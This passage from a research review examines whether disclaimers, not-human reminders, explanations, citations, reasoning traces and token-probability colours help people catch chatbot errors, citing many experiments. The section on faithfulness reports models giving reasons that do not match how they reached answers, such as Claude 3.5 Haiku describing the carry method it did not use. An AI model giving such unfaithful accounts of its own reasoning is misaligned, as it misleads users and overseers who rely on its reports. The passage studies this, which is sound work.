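One difference is where the warning appears. Users can learn to ignore a footer because it sits outside the answer and never changes. Bo and colleagues put their disclaimer in the last sentence of the reply, where people would reach it just before deciding. But none of these trials tested the same words in both places with comparable groups, and the wording differed too. Position may not be enough by itself. Spearing and colleagues placed ChatGPT's own two-sentence warning directly after their misleading article on tax cuts, and it did not reduce the article's influence.

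The effect of a warning also depends on how much people rely on the advice without one. Without a warning, Kıyak and colleagues' medical students switched answers in about 15% of cases, while Bo and colleagues' participants followed 56% of the harmful advice on the logic questions. A warning can therefore reduce reliance more in the second group.

Whether people can check an answer they doubt probably matters more. Everything needed to judge a logic question is on the page, so someone who rereads it may find the flaw in a bad argument, whereas nobody can count the beans hidden in the middle of a jar. This would explain why the same disclaimer seemed to help with one task and not the other, and why warnings worked in Vicente and Matute's easy visual task. This explanation is a conjecture made after the results, but researchers could test it by varying how easy the answers are to check.

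The most important difference between the experiment and real products is how often people see the disclaimer. Bo and colleagues' participants saw it no more than four times in a session of about ten minutes. They therefore list alarm fatigue, the tendency to stop responding to alarms that keep going off when nothing is wrong, as a limit on their finding. They suspect that a fixed disclaimer works best on new users or in short, occasional chats.

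Someone who asks a chatbot ten questions a day sees the warning 3,650 times a year. If the chatbot gets 5% of the answers wrong, 95 of every 100 warnings come with a correct answer, and if it gets 1% wrong, 99 do. A fixed warning therefore becomes easier to ignore as models improve, and ignoring it is not unreasonable.

Bo and colleagues suggest putting differently worded disclaimers into the conversation, or showing them only where errors are especially common. Suppose a chatbot gets five of every 100 answers wrong, and a company can identify ten answers that contain half of those errors. If the company warns only about those ten, 25% of the answers with warnings will be wrong, compared with 5% if every answer has one. People would have a better reason to check the answers with warnings, but they might be less careful with the rest, as with a list of weak points.

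We don't yet know how quickly a warning wears off. *The Transparency Trap* (2026), a study in which 52 mostly young and well-educated people rated AI answers, found disclaimers ineffective but leaves the effect of repeated exposure to future work. Bo et al., Kıyak et al. and Zhou et al. each tested people in a single session. The hundredth warning might have much less effect than the first, but finding out would require a trial that follows ordinary users for weeks.

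### Reminders that a chatbot is not human

Another standard message tells people that they are talking to a machine, and laws in New York and California now require some chatbots to repeat it. It serves a different purpose from a disclaimer about mistakes. Legislators hope that people who keep in mind that a chatbot has no feelings will be less likely to become emotionally dependent on it.

Adults who use a chatbot usually know that it is an AI. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes an experiment in which people discussed policy questions with a chatbot. Of the 509 who saw no label, 98% still said afterwards that they had been talking to an AI chatbot. People's memory of labels is also unreliable, as 29.5% of this group reported having seen one. Another group saw a message saying that the chatbot would try to persuade them, and this made it less persuasive. The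 message may have had this effect because it gave people new information.

A label can have a large effect when it changes what people believe about their conversation partner. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026), 492 people had written conversations designed to build friendship quickly, with replies from either a person or a language model. In the more personal conversations, the model's replies produced stronger feelings of closeness than the human ones, but only when the researchers labelled them as human. This supports telling people at the start whether they are talking to an AI. It is weaker evidence about reminding someone who downloaded a companion app knowing it was an AI.

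*CompanionSim* (2026) comes closer to testing a reminder. In its study of 628 Americans, people found a chatbot less likeable and trusted its competence less when its replies mentioned that it was an AI. But the participants were rating conversations, and such replies may not weaken an attachment that someone has formed over months.

Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue in a February 2026 opinion paper that repeatedly reminding people that a chatbot isn't human could do harm. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises their argument. They cite studies showing that people in relationships with chatbots know their companion isn't human and become attached anyway. Some confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and so won't judge them, tease them or tell the whole school. Confiding tends to deepen attachment, so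 a reminder might strengthen the bond it was supposed to weaken.

They worry more about lonely people. Someone whose only source of comfort is a chatbot may feel even more alone when told again that nobody is there. The researchers fear that in the most extreme cases, a reminder that the companion can't be reached in this world could feed suicidal thoughts. They think reminders are less risky in less emotional conversations, and want research on when a chatbot should give them.

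The first half of this argument is well supported, at least for adults. The 98% figure comes from adults in an online experiment, and children or people in a mental health crisis may be less clear about what they are talking to. The second half is plausible but untested. There seems to be no trial that gave some lonely users regular reminders and others none, so the size of the harm and of any benefit is unknown.

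The effect of reminding people that a chatbot is a machine may depend on whether they become attached because they forget this or because they experience it as human-like anyway. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) set out to test part of this by assigning people to use the companion app Replika or play games for three weeks. Its hypothesis was that people who want more social contact see more humanity in the chatbot, and that this makes the conversations affect their other relationships more. If so, a factual reminder might not reduce attachment, because a person can know that Replika is software and still feel that it listens. Zhou and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Their risk cards moved people towards ordinary web search for medical questions, but for emotional companionship people preferred chatbots to search whether or not they had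 seen the cards.

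## Do reasons and sources help people catch wrong answers?

Unlike a disclaimer, an explanation of an answer could let a reader catch a particular mistake. If a chatbot recommends driving over taking the train because "the drive takes two hours", someone who knows it takes longer than that can distrust the advice. A link to a source could do the same for a reader who opens it. But reasons can also persuade people to accept a wrong answer.

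### Experiments before chatbots

Researchers first studied this question with AI systems that made predictions or sorted things into categories. Several early experiments seemed to show that people decide better when an AI explains its advice. But the AI in those experiments was much more accurate than the people, so explanations could have helped by making people follow its advice more often, whether or not it was right.

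To rule this out, *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) used questions that people and the AI answered about equally well. The 1,626 participants, recruited online, either judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive or answered logic questions from the LSAT. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. Everyone who worked with the AI saw its recommendation and a confidence score, and some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted the words that had influenced the AI most. For the LSAT, it was a short written argument for the recommended option. No program could write good arguments at the time, so one of the researchers prepared them, including arguments for the wrong options.

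On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone, 89% with the recommendation and score, and 88% when highlighting was added. Adding an explanation did not significantly improve accuracy over the recommendation and score alone in any of the three tasks. On the beer reviews and the LSAT, explaining the recommendation tended to raise accuracy when the AI was right and lower it when the AI was wrong, so the two effects roughly cancelled out.

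On the book reviews, the explanations instead raised accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot the AI's mistakes on these reviews by themselves, and participants learned after each answer whether they had been right. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people saw the AI make obvious mistakes and learned to rely on it less.

Perhaps people don't read explanations closely enough to benefit from them. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tried to make people think before they followed an AI's advice. Their 199 participants looked at photos of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate from a list of about ten, and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements and showed how much carbohydrate each would save. It was right about 75% of the meals, and on the rest it overlooked the ingredient with the most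 carbohydrate.

Some participants saw the suggestion and explanation immediately. Others used one of three thinking-first designs, which made them answer alone before seeing the suggestion, click a button to see it, or wait 30 seconds for it. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to remove and how often they followed a wrong suggestion.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Thinking-first designs |
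|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |

On the meals the AI got wrong, people did far worse with an explained suggestion than with no AI. The thinking-first designs recovered a little under half of that loss. They didn't raise accuracy over all the meals, so people must have lost about as much on the meals the AI got right as they gained on the others. This usually happens when people become warier of all the AI's suggestions.

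Participants found the thinking-first designs more complex, and over-relied least on the versions they liked and trusted least. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more. When the AI was wrong, they found the best complete replacement 11% of the time with thinking-first designs and 2% of the time without. Other participants did so 6% and 3% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance.

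### When checking is cheaper than doing the task

Buçinca and colleagues attribute over-reliance to mental shortcuts. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, propose that people also weigh effort against benefits, though not necessarily consciously. Someone with AI advice can follow it without thinking, do the task alone or check the advice. An explanation reduces over-reliance if it makes checking easy enough to be worthwhile.

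Suppose a right answer to a yes-or-no question is worth ten minutes of someone's effort, and the AI is right 80% of the time. Following the AI takes no effort and is worth eight minutes on average. Working out the answer takes seven minutes, for a net gain of three. If checking the AI's explanation takes five minutes, the net gain is five, so the person does best by following the AI without checking. If checking takes one minute, the net gain is nine, so checking is best.

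In this example, checking the AI's answer is better than following it blindly if checking takes less than two minutes, which is the chance of an error (20%) times the value of a right answer (ten minutes). If the AI is right 95% of the time, the limit is half a minute. Explanations therefore have to become quicker to check as models improve, or sensible people will stop checking.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five studies with 731 people, who solved mazes with a simulated AI. The AI's explanation was a highlighted path. On easy mazes, people over-relied equally with and without the explanation. On harder mazes, where tracing a path takes far less effort than finding one, explanations reduced over-reliance. The reduction was larger when the explanations were easier to follow, and people over-relied less when a correct answer earned them more money. In the last study,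 people put a higher money value on explanations when the mazes were harder and when the explanations were easier to understand.

This could account for many of the earlier failures. Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that reading an AI's reasons for an answer to a reading-comprehension question takes about as much effort as reading the passage. But mazes are an unusually favourable case, because anyone can see whether a path runs through a wall.

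Fok and Weld make the related argument that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. They compare a good explanation to the solution of a hard puzzle, which may take hours to find but seconds to check. They sorted 29 earlier experimental results by whether the explanations let people verify the AI's answer. In the five where they did, people working with the AI did better than either the people or the AI alone. In the other 24, the team either didn't outperform both or did so just as well without the explanations.

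The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld were classifying studies whose results were already known. Whether an explanation verifies an answer can also depend on what the answer is. In a maze, a path that reaches the exit proves there is a way out, but a path that hits a wall doesn't prove there is none.

Most of what people ask chatbots is harder to check than a path through a maze, and more like a question about beer reviews. Highlighted words or general considerations can make an answer look reasonable without showing whether it's right. A quotation from a trusted source can settle a factual question, and a short proof can settle a mathematical one, but a paragraph on why someone should change jobs can't settle whether they should.

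### Reasons written by language models

Language models give reasons without being asked. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) measured how those reasons affected 308 American adults. Each participant answered eight questions with help from a fictitious model, "Theta", which was right on half of them. The questions were surprising and had two options, a kind that Allison Chen's group later reused in its video experiment. Theta's replies came with or without an explanation, and with or without links to three sources.

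Kim and colleagues got explanations for wrong answers by asking ChatGPT why each wrong answer was correct. For all 12 questions, it produced an argument much like the ones it produced when they asked the question normally. The table shows how often participants' final answers agreed with Theta's.

| Theta's reply | Theta right | Theta wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
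| Answer and links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations without links raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. They also made people much less likely to write down a follow-up question. When Theta was wrong, people wrote one after 65.3% of replies without an explanation, compared with 27.6% of replies with an explanation. The explanations seem to have satisfied people's curiosity when more questions would have helped.

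However, explanations can increase over-reliance without increasing wrong answers. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, explanations raised agreement by 11 percentage points when Theta was right and by less than five when it was wrong. If Theta had been right nine times out of ten and people had followed its right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the experiment, they would have answered about 72% of the questions correctly with explanations and 63% without. Persuasive explanations are mainly dangerous when the model is often wrong or its mistakes are serious.

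In a smaller fact-checking experiment with 16 people per group, Si and colleagues (2024) also found that a model's explanations made people rely on it more, including when it was wrong. They warn in their title that language models help people check claims "except when they are convincingly wrong".

Explanations can also make people less selective about which predictions they follow. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared people who saw only an AI's predictions with people who also saw a language model's explanations. Those who saw only the predictions followed the right ones more often than the wrong ones. With explanations, people followed the predictions more overall, but the gap between the two shrank, and their accuracy didn't improve even though the AI was fairly accurate. Persuasive explanations also made them take longer to decide.

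People's knowledge of the subject probably matters too. According to DHInsights (2026), a study published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026 had laypeople and primary care physicians diagnose skin conditions from photographs with different kinds of AI help. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that explanations from a language model raised laypeople's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when the AI was wrong. If those are percentage points, the AI would have to be right in more than about 62% of cases for the explanations to help laypeople on average.

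Physicians' accuracy held steady even when they got bad advice with a convincing rationale. But the AI-trained doctors in Pakistan scored 14 points lower when some of ChatGPT's recommendations contained errors, so expertise doesn't guarantee that people will catch wrong answers. MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* found that laypeople were more convinced by vague or generic explanations. This may be because people look for a reason to disagree, and a vague explanation contains little that could be false.

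The most alarming result comes from a trial with 111 medical students who had not yet started their main hospital training. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, gave them exam questions with a correct AI explanation, a misleading one or none. Solan (2026), a journalist, reported the figures from an early, unedited version of the paper.

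| | No explanation | Correct explanation | Misleading explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 21% | 23% | 9% |
| Wrong answers that matched the option promoted by the misleading explanation | 25% | 30% | 70% |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 3 | 1.42 | 1.90 | 1.92 |

Misleading explanations clearly did harm, and they made students as confident as correct ones did. Teng and colleagues conclude that the harm from false explanations outweighs the benefit from correct ones.

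It is puzzling that correct explanations helped so little. Students picked the promoted wrong option on about 64% of all questions after a misleading explanation, compared with about 20% after no explanation. A correct explanation that pointed to the right option just as plainly should have led many more students to pick it, but right answers rose by only two points. Perhaps the correct explanations were less explicit, or the wrong options were more tempting. The trial shows that misleading explanations can steer beginners, but it is weaker evidence that correct ones are useless.

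In one experiment, by contrast, explanations helped people when the AI was wrong. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered LSAT questions with either an AI's prediction alone or the prediction and an explanation written by a language model. When the prediction was wrong, people found the right answer 47.5% of the time with explanations, compared with 27.5% without them. Explanations also raised agreement with right predictions from 62.5% to 89.2%.

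Overall accuracy was 72.5% with explanations and 48.5% without. Judging by these figures, the AI was right on about 60% of the questions, so people with explanations did better than if they had always followed it. Explanations by human experts helped much less, with an overall accuracy of 55.5%.

Fok and Weld's theory offers a possible reason. Readers can check an LSAT argument on the spot, so a good explanation can direct them to the step that matters, and a bad one may contain a visible gap. Bansal and colleagues found no such benefit on the same kind of question, but their explanations for wrong options were arguments a person had written to sound plausible. Even in the successful experiment, people failed to correct more than half of the AI's errors.

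Visible contradictions also helped people catch wrong answers in Kim and colleagues' experiment. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One reply included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. People agreed with 69.7% of the self-contradictory wrong replies and 83.3% of the consistent ones (p = 0.002).

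Doubting contradictory answers helped people here, unlike in Chen's later experiment, because only wrong answers contained contradictions. But Kim and colleagues didn't control which explanations had contradictions, so the three questions where they appeared may have differed from the others in other ways. Newer models may also contradict themselves less often, which would give users fewer clues that an answer is wrong.

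### Links and citations

A link gives the reader something to check the answer against, so it should help more than a paragraph of reasons. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, links without an explanation raised agreement with right answers from 67.2% to 73.4% and lowered agreement with wrong ones from 78.2% to 68.2%. Few other interventions have improved both rates.

This happened even though 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source, and people opened at least one in only about a quarter of the replies that had them. When they did, they spent about twice as long on the question (2.11 minutes compared with 1.08) and were right more often. On questions that Theta got wrong, they were right 37.0% of the time if they had opened a source and 24.2% if they hadn't.

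People chose whether to click, so some of this gap may be due to differences between people who check sources and people who don't. Even among those who opened a source on these questions, only 37% ended up with the right answer.

The experiment's conditions also favoured links. The sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate, which isn't always true of the links chatbots provide. Participants saw some replies with links and some without, so a missing link stood out. One called it "a red flag", and 29 said they had submitted a different answer from Theta's because it gave no sources. This clue would disappear if every reply had links.

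Adding an explanation to a reply with links helped people when Theta was right but hurt them when it was wrong. When Theta was right, people answered correctly 79.9% of the time with both and 73.4% with links alone. When Theta was wrong, they answered correctly 23.1% of the time with both and 31.8% with links alone. At these rates, links alone lead to more correct answers only if the model is right less than about 57% of the time. If the model is right 90% of the time, people would answer about 74% of questions correctly with both and 69% with links alone. A company with an accurate model therefore has little reason to remove the explanations, unless accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

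Ding and colleagues (2025) found that citations raised people's trust in a model's answers even when the citations were random, but that trust fell among people who checked them. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a paper on how people question answers in real conversations, summarizes earlier experiments as showing that access to sources may help people identify wrong answers, but that citations can raise trust even when they provide weak support.

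Checking that a source supports the answer may not be enough either. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), physicians answered questions alone and then with a language model, and judged whether its citations supported its answers. The table shows what they did when their first answer differed from the model's.

| | Citation did not support the answer | Citation supported the answer |
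|---|---|---|
| Adopted the model's answer when it was right and they were wrong | 34% | 77% |
| Kept their own answer when it was right and the model was wrong | 92% | 35% |

When the citation didn't support the answer, the physicians were cautious but quite selective, following 34% of the right advice and 8% of the wrong advice. When it did, they relied on the advice much more and were much less selective, following 77% of the right advice and 65% of the wrong advice.

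The researchers didn't randomly assign which answers had good citations, so the supported answers may also have been more plausible in other ways. But the result shows a limit of sources as a safeguard. A genuine document can support a wrong answer, for example if a model cites a dosing guideline for adults when asked about a child. To catch that mistake, a reader has to check both that the source matches what the model wrote and that it applies to the question.

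### Showing the model's reasoning text

Many recent models write a long passage of working, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they answer. This can help them answer correctly. Most companies show users a summary of the trace, and some developers release the full text. Because the trace may include doubts and abandoned attempts, showing it might help people notice when an answer is unreliable.

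Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, tested this on 752 people who played hiring managers. For each invented candidate, participants decided alone whether to hire, saw a Gemini model's recommendation and then decided again. The recommendation came with no reasoning, brief reasoning or long reasoning that reached the same conclusion in three ways. In the first 20 rounds, participants and the AI had the same information. In the next 20, participants also saw a rating of the candidate's personality, which strongly affected the right decision, and the researchers told them that the AI didn't have it.

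| | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI, same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement with the AI, extra information | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy from the extra information | 18.2% | 16.2% | 15.0% |

The AI's reasoning led people to make less use of information that only they had. This is a realistic worry because chatbot users often know something relevant that isn't in the prompt, such as how a relative behaves or what a landlord said last week. The effect was modest, two or three points of accuracy, and people in every group still did much better with the extra information. In the first 20 rounds, agreeing more with the AI led to slightly better decisions, because the AI was the better judge when both had the same facts. The length of the reasoning made little difference.

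*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) looked at questions that people couldn't easily check. High-school graduates judged whether an AI had correctly solved eight problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. The AI had solved half of them. Each of the five groups had 25 people and saw different material alongside the AI's answers.

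| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Summary of the reasoning text | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Full reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, people who saw the full reasoning accepted many more right answers than people who saw only the answer, but almost exactly the same number of wrong ones. This is weak support for the paper's conclusion that reasoning text makes people accept answers whether or not they are right. The conclusion fits the results for the one-sided argument better, although accepted wrong answers rose by only about four points there.

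Showing arguments for and against an answer is promising, but the evidence is weak so far. The researchers favour this approach, and the group that saw both sides accepted the fewest wrong answers. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the seven-point gap between this group and the answer-only group could easily be chance. The group that saw a summary also accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than the answer-only group, by smaller margins. Bansal and colleagues had already tried showing reasons for the AI's two most likely answers, which seemed to deter over-reliance in their pilot study but didn't raise overall accuracy.

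In Palod and colleagues' experiment, people judged answers more accurately when they rated the reasoning text as unhelpful than when they rated it as helpful. When they rated it as unhelpful, they accepted 35.6% of the answers, and 66.7% of their judgements were correct. When they rated it as helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers, and 55.8% of their judgements were correct. Confusing reasoning may therefore be a mild warning sign, while clear reasoning seems to reassure people more than it should.

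Finding errors by reading the text is also hard. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed 800 people one item each. Each item had a picture, a short story, a model's step-by-step reasoning and its verdict on whether the behaviour in the story was morally acceptable. The researchers had planted an error in some of the reasoning, and they asked participants directly whether it contained one.

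Participants noticed 69.0% of contradictions and 66.3% of invented details, but only 39.4% of omissions, where the reasoning skipped an important step. When there was no planted error, 15.5% of people still reported one, so some of the detections were probably guesses. Omissions were also the most common error in the reasoning of the six models Park and colleagues examined. People who weren't told to look for errors would presumably notice even fewer. Participants' trust in the system closely followed their agreement with its verdict (r = 0.82), so a reader who likes the conclusion may see no need to check the steps.

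### Are the stated reasons the real ones?

Many people read a model's reasons as an account of how it reached its answer. Before their main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT while thinking aloud, and nine read its replies this way to some extent. Step-by-step working and links encouraged this belief. Three participants who knew a lot about language models rejected it. One said ChatGPT was "trained to provide answers that look like an explanation".

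Those three had good reason for doubt. Neither next-token prediction nor training on human ratings requires a model's reasons to match the calculations that led to its answer. An explanation written after the answer can't have produced it. If the model writes its reasons first, they can affect the answer because the model then uses them as part of its input. But it may already be likely to give one answer and write reasons that lead to it.

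Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the sum, another worked out its last digit, and the model combined the two to get 95. When asked how it had done this, the model's answer described the method taught in schools, which is to add the ones, carry the 1 and add the tens. That method also gives 95, but the model hadn't used it.

Researchers call stated reasons faithful if they reflect what led to the answer. Users can't judge faithfulness by how helpful an explanation feels. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, the model DeepSeek R1 produced the answers, but a different model wrote one-sided arguments for them afterwards. Participants said that 83.0% of these arguments helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with only 56.5% of R1's own reasoning texts.

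A right answer doesn't show that the reasons given for it are faithful either. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) reports that, in tests of models that support medical decisions, the reasons given for correct answers were often less faithful than those given for incorrect ones.

Fok and Weld argue that someone deciding whether to accept a single answer needs only a reason they can check, so it is largely irrelevant whether that reason reflects how the model reached the answer. For example, a person can use the school method of addition to confirm that 36 plus 59 is 95, however the model did the sum.

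Faithfulness matters more when people use the reasons a model gives for one answer to predict how good its next answer will be. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* gives the example of a medical student who has memorised that elderly patients with sudden confusion usually have delirium. The student may score well in exams but will miss the patient whose diagnosis depends on a subtle sign in a heart tracing. Similarly, a doctor who repeatedly reads a model's sensible remarks about heart tracings could conclude that the model uses the tracings, when it has actually relied on the patients' ages.

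## Does showing token probabilities help people find errors?

The reasons a language model gives for an answer may not match the calculation that produced it. Token probabilities come directly from that calculation, and an interface can use them to colour the words of an answer, usually with red for low probability. Unlike a disclaimer, the colours vary from word to word, so they could help a reader find the one wrong figure in a paragraph.

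Experiments on showing token probabilities have had conflicting results. In one, colours marking the probabilities more than doubled the share of people who chose correctly on a question where the model tended to err. In others, the colours made no detectable difference, or made people agree more with the model's answers, whether right or wrong.

### From probabilities to colours

Most displays start from each token's log probability, the natural logarithm of its probability. A probability of 1 has a log probability of 0, and lower probabilities have more negative ones. Companies don't always provide them. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) used GPT-3 for one experiment in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* because they couldn't get token probabilities for GPT-3.5. *LLM-FACETS* (2026), which describes a tool for auditing language models, lists OpenAI, DeepSeek and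 xAI as companies that provide log probabilities.

Models often split a word into several tokens, so a display has to combine their probabilities. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, averaged the log probabilities of a word's parts and converted the result into an uncertainty score:

uncertainty = 1 − exp(average log probability)

Suppose a model writes "uncertainty" as the tokens "un", "certain" and "ty", with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. The log probabilities are about −0.11, −0.22 and −0.69, which average −0.34. Since exp(−0.34) is about 0.71, the word's uncertainty score is about 1 − 0.71 = 0.29. The display shades the word red, and higher scores get darker shades.

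Averaging token probabilities can hide one doubtful token in a word. If a model writes the year 1987 as "198" with a probability of 0.95 and "7" with a probability of 0.3, the geometric mean gives an uncertainty of about 0.47, even though only the last digit is in doubt. *Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Evidence* (2025) instead gives each word the uncertainty of its most uncertain token. That rule would give 1987 an uncertainty of 0.7, though the paper doesn't measure token uncertainty this way.

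Designers also have to decide when to colour a word. Bo and colleagues coloured tokens pink if their log probability was below −0.5 (a probability of about 0.61) and red if it was below −1 (about 0.37). They then extended the colour by hand to whole words and removed it from articles such as "the". In their display, the "ty" in the example would have turned all of "uncertainty" pink, while the averaged score of 0.71 would have left it plain. *LLM-FACETS* uses red only for probabilities below 0.2 and orange for those between 0.2 and 0.4, so the same word can look doubtful in one tool and ordinary in another.

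### Why an improbable word need not be wrong

A token probability measures how likely a word was compared with the alternatives at that point in the text. Uncertainty about a fact can lower it, but so can many harmless factors.

Suppose a model is describing a hotel and gives "lovely", "beautiful" and "gorgeous" a probability of 0.3 each. Whichever it writes will have an uncertainty of 0.7, and Bo and colleagues' display would colour it red, although all three words are fine. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) describes the same problem with answers to questions. If "computer" and "PC" are both correct, they share the probability, so each can look less likely than it should. The paper corrects for this by adjusting each option for how likely it is in that kind of task, whatever the question. But this method needs a list of options, which an open reply doesn't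 have.

A false word with a high probability is more dangerous. A model that learned from many pages repeating the myth that bats are blind might write "blind" with a probability of 0.9. The uncertainty would be only 0.1, so a reader would see the false sentence with no colour on it. Spatharioti and colleagues point out that training on human ratings can also weaken the link between a token's probability and the truth.

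Each probability also depends on the words already written. If a model invents a study, the author's first name may have a low probability, but the surname, university and title that follow may all have high ones because they fit what came before. The display would then mark the start of the invention and leave most of it unmarked.

Token probabilities also separate correct from incorrect output better in some models than in others. *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* (2026) measured the uncertainty of small models writing code by how spread out their token probabilities were. One Qwen model wrote 139 correct programs, mostly with low uncertainty, and few of its 25 incorrect programs had uncertainty that low. A Llama model wrote 85 correct programs and 79 incorrect ones, and many of the incorrect ones had uncertainty as low as the correct ones. Displaying the Llama model's probabilities would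 therefore reassure people about many programs that contain errors.

Even a fairly good display gives mostly false alarms if it covers every word. Suppose an answer has 200 words, one of them wrong, and the display colours 80% of wrong words and 10% of right ones. It will colour about 20 right words and probably the wrong one, so only about 4% of the coloured words will be wrong. If the display covers only the answer's ten figures, one of which is wrong, it will colour about one right figure and probably the wrong one. Nearly half of the coloured figures will then be wrong, so readers have a much better reason to check them.

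### Colours on figures: choosing a car

The most encouraging result comes from an experiment that coloured only numbers. Spatharioti and colleagues asked people to imagine running a city delivery service and to choose between two SUVs. The better SUV had more cargo space for its length.

In the first experiment, 90 people used either a search engine or a tool based on GPT-3.5. The tool cut the time per decision from 3.4 minutes to 1.6, and both groups were about equally accurate on four easy comparisons. The last comparison involved a Toyota 4Runner, for which the model often gave the cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down. On that comparison, 93% of search engine users chose correctly, compared with 47% of tool users. Nobody who got a wrong answer from the tool asked again about just one car or one measurement.

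In the second experiment, 120 people used a tool based on GPT-3. One group saw plain text. A second group saw each measurement coloured red if its token probability was 50% or less and green if it was higher. A third group saw the red but not the green. For a figure such as 47.2, the colour depended only on the token "47". Participants made three decisions, and the model tended to be wrong on the third.

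| | Plain text | Red and green | Red only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right choice when the model tended to be wrong | 26% | 58% | 53% |

Both improvements are statistically significant. All three groups did well on the two easy comparisons, but the plain-text group did much worse than chance on the last one, so the model had clearly misled them.

The colours also affected when people checked the tool's answers. Some people began by asking the tool for the whole comparison at once. Of the 19 who did this with plain text, only two asked a meaningful follow-up question. Among those who saw colours, 5 of 24 asked one on the second decision, when the tool's first answer was right, and 15 of 31 did on the third, when it was usually wrong.

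The conditions were unusually favourable, though. The researchers arranged for the wrong figures to have low probabilities, so the red usually fell on the error. They also gave the model the correct measurements for every query except the first one on the last decision, so anyone who asked again got the right figures. In ordinary use, a model may repeat its mistake, as ChatGPT did when a lawyer asked it whether a case it had invented was real.

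The experiment also didn't test a wrong figure shown in green. The wrong 4Runner figure was a real measurement, but not the one asked for, and a model could plausibly give such a figure a high probability. The experiment is good evidence that people respond to a warning on a wrong figure, but it doesn't show how often token probabilities would flag one.

### Colours on code

In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested highlights that often fell in the wrong places. Thirty programmers at a large American technology company each corrected three short Python programs written by OpenAI's Codex model, with up to ten minutes for each. One program had no highlights, one had highlights on tokens with a probability below 0.694, and one had highlights on tokens that other programmers were likely to change.

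To make the likely-edit highlights, the researchers first asked nine other programmers to fix the same programs, six per program. They then highlighted any token that at least four of the six had changed. Both displays coloured about the same amount of code, 205 characters for token probability and 203 for likely edits.

| | No highlights | Low token probability | Likely edits |
|---|---|---|---|
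| Average time | 9.3 minutes | 9.6 minutes | 8.6 minutes |
| Automatic tests passed | 38.3% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| Highlighted tokens that programmers changed | n/a | 26.1% | 64.7% |
| Usefulness of highlights, from 1 to 7 | n/a | 2.93 | 3.92 |

Highlighting by token probability gave no significant benefit over plain code (p = 0.511 for time). Programmers were significantly faster with likely-edit highlights than with token-probability highlights (p = 0.003), but their advantage over plain code was only marginally significant (p = 0.066). The differences in tests passed could be due to chance. The time limit probably made the measured gain in speed smaller, because about 70% of programmers ran out of time with plain code or token-probability highlights, compared with 44% with likely-edit highlights.

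The programs show why the two displays differed. One was supposed to convert a number into base 7 but added an extra "0" to every result. The likely-edit display coloured only that "0". The token-probability display coloured correct words such as "class", "if" and "return", where the code could have continued in several ways. In another program, it failed to colour an incorrect function name and words that don't exist in Python. It also tended to colour new variable names, since a programmer can call a variable almost anything. One participant called the highlights "noise" and ignored them.

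Programmers changed 23.2% of the low-probability tokens without highlights and 26.1% with them. For the tokens likely to be edited, the share rose from 46.5% to 64.7%. The highlights seem to have had an effect mainly when they marked something a programmer could see was worth changing.

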